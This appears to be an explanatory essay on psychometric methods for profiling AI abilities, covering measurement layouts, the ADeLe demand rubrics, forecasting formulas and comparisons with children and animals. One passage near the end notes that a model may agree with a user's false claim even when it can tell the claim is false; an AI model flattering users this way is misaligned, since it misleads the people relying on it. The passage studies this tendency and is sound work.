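The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo wanted tests that do not take humans as the standard. In a 2013 paper, *A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles*, he defines universal psychometrics as the evaluation of cognitive abilities in any kind of subject, including humans, animals and machines. A task's difficulty would come from the task itself, for example the length of the shortest program that solves it, rather than from how many people fail it.

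Hernández-Orallo gives an example of a measure that would not carry over from people to machines. Researchers had found that they could partly predict people's intelligence from what they "liked" on Facebook, with a correlation of .39. Liking science, thunderstorms or curly fries went with higher scores. The measure works only because these tastes happen to go with higher test scores in people. A program could easily be set to like curly fries without any change in its intelligence.

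Universal psychometrics is more a research programme than a finished test, and Hernández-Orallo described the evaluation of machine intelligence as still in its infancy. He later helped develop both of the other methods, which are more practical.

### Measurement layouts

A failure on one task can have several explanations. Suppose a program controls a simulated animal, and food disappears behind one of three walls. To get the food, the program has to understand that the food still exists, remember which wall hides it and find a way there over some ramps. If it fails, any of these abilities could be missing. But if it does well on other tasks that need memory, and on others with difficult ramps, the most likely explanation is that it does not understand that hidden objects still exist.

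Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) turned this reasoning into a calculation in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. The researchers draw a diagram, called a measurement layout, of how a task's features and a subject's abilities combine to produce success or failure. Software then infers the ability levels that would best explain each subject's results. It does this separately for each subject, so a subject's profile stays the same if others join or leave the study.

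The team first tried the method on 68 programs from the Animal-AI competition, using 69 simple foraging tasks. The layout contained two abilities (navigation and vision), a preference for left or right, and an allowance for unexplained errors. One program, Juohmaru, succeeded 54% of the time. The software estimated its navigation at 2.50 on a scale ending at 5.3 and its vision at 0.92 on a scale ending at 1.9, with wide margins of error (1.08 and 0.44 respectively). These estimates fitted its behaviour, because it did worse as the food got smaller or further away.

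Burden and colleagues tested whether profiles could predict new results by repeatedly hiding a fifth of the tasks from the software and using it to forecast the results on those tasks. For programs that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, the forecasts were better than ones based on the program's overall success rate. Programs that nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed left little to predict.

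Nobody knew the true abilities of the competition programs, so the researchers also split into two teams. One team invented 30 agents with known abilities and simulated their results on tests involving hidden objects. The other team tried to work out the abilities from the results alone and described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did best with agents that had one specific weakness.

The second team could not use the layout to identify the "fraudsters", agents that appeared to understand hidden objects but used tricks such as going to where they had last seen the food. Another agent understood hidden objects only in tasks with cups. The layout did not include the type of task, so the team concluded that this agent lacked the ability. A layout covers only the explanations its designers thought of, and finding others requires control experiments like the ones that exposed Clever Hans.

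### Rating the demands of a question

Measurement layouts require experts to draw the diagram and describe the tasks. ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", automates much of this work for written questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

The researchers wrote 18 rubrics, each rating one demand of a question from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven cover mental abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, five cover kinds of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess. The language model GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. Five of the researchers also made a sample of 900 of these ratings by hand, and GPT-4o's ratings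 mostly agreed with theirs.

To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, Zhou and colleagues use only the questions where no other demand is higher than the demand for that knowledge. They plot how often the model is right at each level of that demand and fit a curve. For Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, the curve crosses 50% at level 4.3, so its ability is 4.3. It may still fail some questions below that level.

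The ability level depends less on the mix of questions than an ordinary score does. Llama got 62% of those science questions right. If the testers had repeated the hardest questions 500 times, its score would have dropped below 40%, but its success rate at each level of difficulty, and therefore its ability level, would not have changed.

This distinction helps with the argument over whether language models can reason. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another, because the second is much more demanding. A sceptic and an enthusiast could each cite an accurate score. It is more useful to ask how demanding the reasoning can get before the model fails half the time.

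### From a profile to a forecast

The simplest curve for a single ability has the same form as the one behind the Woodcock-Johnson's W scores:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(demand − ability))

where e is about 2.718. The chance is 73% when the demand is one level below the ability and 27% when it is one level above.

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 that faces a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The four abilities could be, for example, arithmetic, understanding other people, reading and logic.

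| Ability | Model's level | Question's demand | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Understanding other people | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Reading | 4 | 1 | 95% |
| Logic | 2 | 0 | 88% |

They predict that the model will fail, because its second ability is too low. The model's average level, 2.25, is well above the average demand, 1.25, so someone who compared only the averages would expect it to succeed.

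The exact forecast depends on whether one ability can make up for another. If all four are necessary and independent, the chances multiply to about 7%. Burden's team multiplies in this way, since good navigation is no help to a program that cannot see the food. In the supplement to the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) use a kind of average that gives extra weight to low values. If c₁ to cₙ are the chances for n abilities and g is the chance of guessing correctly, one version is

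overall chance = ((c₁^0.25 + … + cₙ^0.25 + g^0.25) ÷ (n + 1))^4

For a question that nobody could guess (g = 0), this gives about 23%.

Both methods predict failure here, but averaging works less well with a longer list of abilities. Suppose a model is two levels short on one ability and three levels above the demand on 17 others. The formula gives it a 70% chance of success, although the curve for the weak ability alone gives 12%, because the surplus on the other abilities offsets the one shortage that matters. Zhou and colleagues found that the formula predicted fairly well which questions a model was more likely to get right, but that its percentages were often wrong. They got better forecasts by training a separate program for each model.

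### How well profiles predict

Each of these programs learns from one model's past results which combinations of demands tend to make that model fail. Zhou's team tested the approach on 15 language models by having the programs predict results on new questions from familiar tasks, then on tasks absent from their training data, and finally on whole benchmarks absent from it.

The figures below are averages across the models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. They show how often a predictor would give a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. A predictor that guessed at random would score .50.

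| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's average score | .50 | .50 | .50 |
| One rating of each question's difficulty | .73 | .70 | .70 |
| A language model trained on the text of the questions | .84 | .79 | .69 |
| All the demand ratings | .84 | .81 | .75 |

An average score doesn't help in choosing between questions, because it gives every question the same chance of success. A single difficulty rating is a fairer comparison. The full set of ratings beats it by about .11 on new tasks but only .05 on new benchmarks, where an advantage would be most useful because they are closer to the situation of someone with an entirely new use for a model.

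The trained programs use the demands of the questions and the model's record, not the model's 18 ability levels. The averaging formula does use the ability levels, and it scored .76 on the same collection of questions, only slightly better than a single difficulty rating. So the evidence that rating questions on many demands helps is stronger than the evidence that 18 ability levels sum up a model well.

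Microsoft's summary gives the method's accuracy on new tasks as about 88%. That appears to be a misreading of the method's .88 score for GPT-4o, which comes from familiar tasks and is not a percentage of correct predictions. On new benchmarks, the method scored .83 for GPT-4o and .71 for o1, a stronger model that reasons step by step.

Zhou and colleagues blame part of the decline on a shortage of very hard questions, and expect a larger and more varied collection to help. The shortage also affects the profiles. They draw the curves by assuming that every model's success falls to zero by level 20, and they give that assumption as much weight as all the real results combined. If a model still answers many level 5 questions correctly, its ability level depends heavily on a guess about questions that nobody has written. This must be a bigger problem for the models of late 2026. The team proposes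 a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10.

### Who chooses the abilities?

People chose all of these lists, and human psychology influenced all of them. ADeLe takes its mental abilities from a list that Hernández-Orallo and others assembled from research on people, animals and AI. They left out working memory and processing speed, which they thought revealed little about machines, but Hendrycks and colleagues include both in their definition of AGI. Two careful teams can therefore choose different abilities and produce different profiles of the same model.

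Zhou and colleagues accept that all such lists reflect a culture, but reply that the categories have to make sense to the people who use them and that a good list should also predict results. Their list predicted results much better than two others, including Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals. On familiar tasks, Bloom's categories scored .66, lower than a single difficulty rating did.

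Predictive accuracy can rule out some bad lists of abilities, but it does not identify a single good one. With only the six most useful ratings, the team's predictions scored .74 on new benchmarks, almost the same as with all the ratings. Predictions from three ratings that do not measure mental ability (how unusual a question is, how long it takes and how easy it is to guess) scored .74 on familiar tasks, though only .64 on new benchmarks. The team warns against dropping the other ratings, because the most useful ones differ between families of models and may differ again for future tests. This is a good reason to keep a long list, but it is not evidence that minds have these particular 18 parts.

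The levels still depend on a comparison with humans, although Zhou and colleagues call the scale absolute and adding another language model to the study would not change anyone's score. They set the levels by how rare a correct answer would be among people. As a rule of thumb, 1 person in 100 could answer a level 3 question and 1 in 1,000 a level 4 question. They did not check this by giving the questions to large samples of people.

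One of their examples suggests that the levels are only rough. They rate the classic false-belief story, in which Sally looks for her marble where she left it, as perhaps level 4 for understanding other minds. By the rule of thumb, only 1 person in 1,000 could solve it, yet many six-year-olds can. A rubric can still put questions in a sensible order if its levels don't match the share of people who can answer them, but those levels can't reliably show which children a model resembles.

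A list of abilities also leaves out how a system tends to behave. A model may agree with a user's false claim even when it can identify the claim as false. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, propose a profile of these tendencies, including how easily pressure changes a model's answers and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) builds on ADeLe to measure tendencies alongside abilities. Tendencies need a different kind of scale because a model can be too cautious or not cautious enough, whereas more ability rarely makes it worse at a task.

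### Infants and animals

ADeLe cannot yet compare a machine with a baby or a crow, because every question is in writing and the team left out hearing, vision and navigation. A crow and a clam would both fail every question, so their results would not show how their abilities differ. A comparison with people is also still missing, because all 15 subjects that Zhou and colleagues profiled were language models.

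They regard the list as a first version that others can extend to robots and to systems that see and hear. New rubrics could also cover finding hidden food or following someone's gaze. But to apply a written rubric, a rater has to know what a task demands. Researchers often disagree about this when the task is for animals, as they did when dogs followed a container instead of the reward inside it.

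Measurement layouts are a better fit because the abilities they have measured, such as keeping track of hidden objects, come from research on infants and animals. A layout can also account for a subject's poor eyesight or preference for one side, so that neither is mistaken for a lack of understanding. But Burden and colleagues have shown this only with programs, which can repeat tasks for as long as a tester likes. A layout needs more results as it includes more abilities, while infants may give only one usable answer before they get bored, and the apes in Herrmann's study spent only a few hours on 16 tasks.

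Researchers could get around this by pooling results from many infants of the same age to build a profile of, say, ten-month-olds in general. That would be enough for a comparison with a machine, but it would lose one of the method's main advantages, which is that it describes an individual without relying on a population. Researchers could also measure two or three abilities at a time, as Burden's team recommends for complicated cases. Either way, a baby's profile would have wide margins of error and many blanks. Untested abilities should be left blank rather than scored as zero, because a zero would mean that someone had tested the ability and found none.

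### Decisions that need one number

A company that can buy only one model has to rank its options. Unless one model is at least as good as the others on every ability, the ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets, and a profile lets the company set those weights to suit the job.

Suppose a firm has to answer 1,000 letters, 900 routine and 100 complicated. A mistake costs £10 on a routine letter and £1,000 on a complicated one.

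| | Routine letters right | Complicated letters right | All letters right | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 60% | 95.1% | £40,090 |
| Model B | 95% | 95% | 95.0% | £5,450 |

Model A has the higher overall score but would cost the firm seven times as much. The firm still compares two numbers, but they are estimates of cost for this particular job, and a firm with different letters would get different estimates. The firm could also use the separate scores to divide the work, giving Model A the routine letters and a person the complicated ones. The total cost would then be £90 for the model's mistakes, plus the cost of the person's time and mistakes.

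Safety rules sometimes need a single cutoff too, such as a level above which a regulator might require extra checks on a model. Since a model with a modest total score can still be very good at finding security flaws, it makes more sense to set a limit for each dangerous ability and apply the rule to any model that exceeds one of them.

A single score is good enough when the abilities rise and fall together and the exceptions matter little. A journalist who wants to show how much language models improved in a year can reasonably use one index. Explaining 18 curves would take much longer, and most of them would go up.

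### Rewriting a vague claim

The claim "This model is as smart as a child" leaves out the child's age and what the child and the model can both do. A precise version must specify at least five things. The figures here are invented.

| Part of the claim | Precise version |
|---|---|
| Age | The comparison is with 60 children aged four. |
| Ability | The task was to see how one toy changed and choose the picture showing the same change in another toy. On 40 puzzles, the model was right 82% of the time and the children 80%. |
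| Conditions | Both saw the pictures on a screen and heard the questions read aloud. Neither had a time limit, and the model could not run code. |
| Reliability | A week later, the model again solved 95% of the puzzles it had solved the first time, and the children 85%. |
| Learning allowed | Both had three practice puzzles with feedback. The children had never seen such puzzles before, but the model may have seen similar ones in training. |

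The last row matters most for judging learning capacity. The scores are nearly equal, but if the model had trained on thousands of similar puzzles, the result shows only that it had reached the children's level of ability. To compare how well they learn, the tester would have to invent a kind of puzzle new to both and record how much practice each needed.

A profile also needs more than one ability. If the same model counted the toys in a photograph correctly 55% of the time and the children did so 90% of the time, a second entry would record those results, with its own conditions and reliability. The profile would then show the model level with four-year-olds at spotting changes and well behind them at counting.
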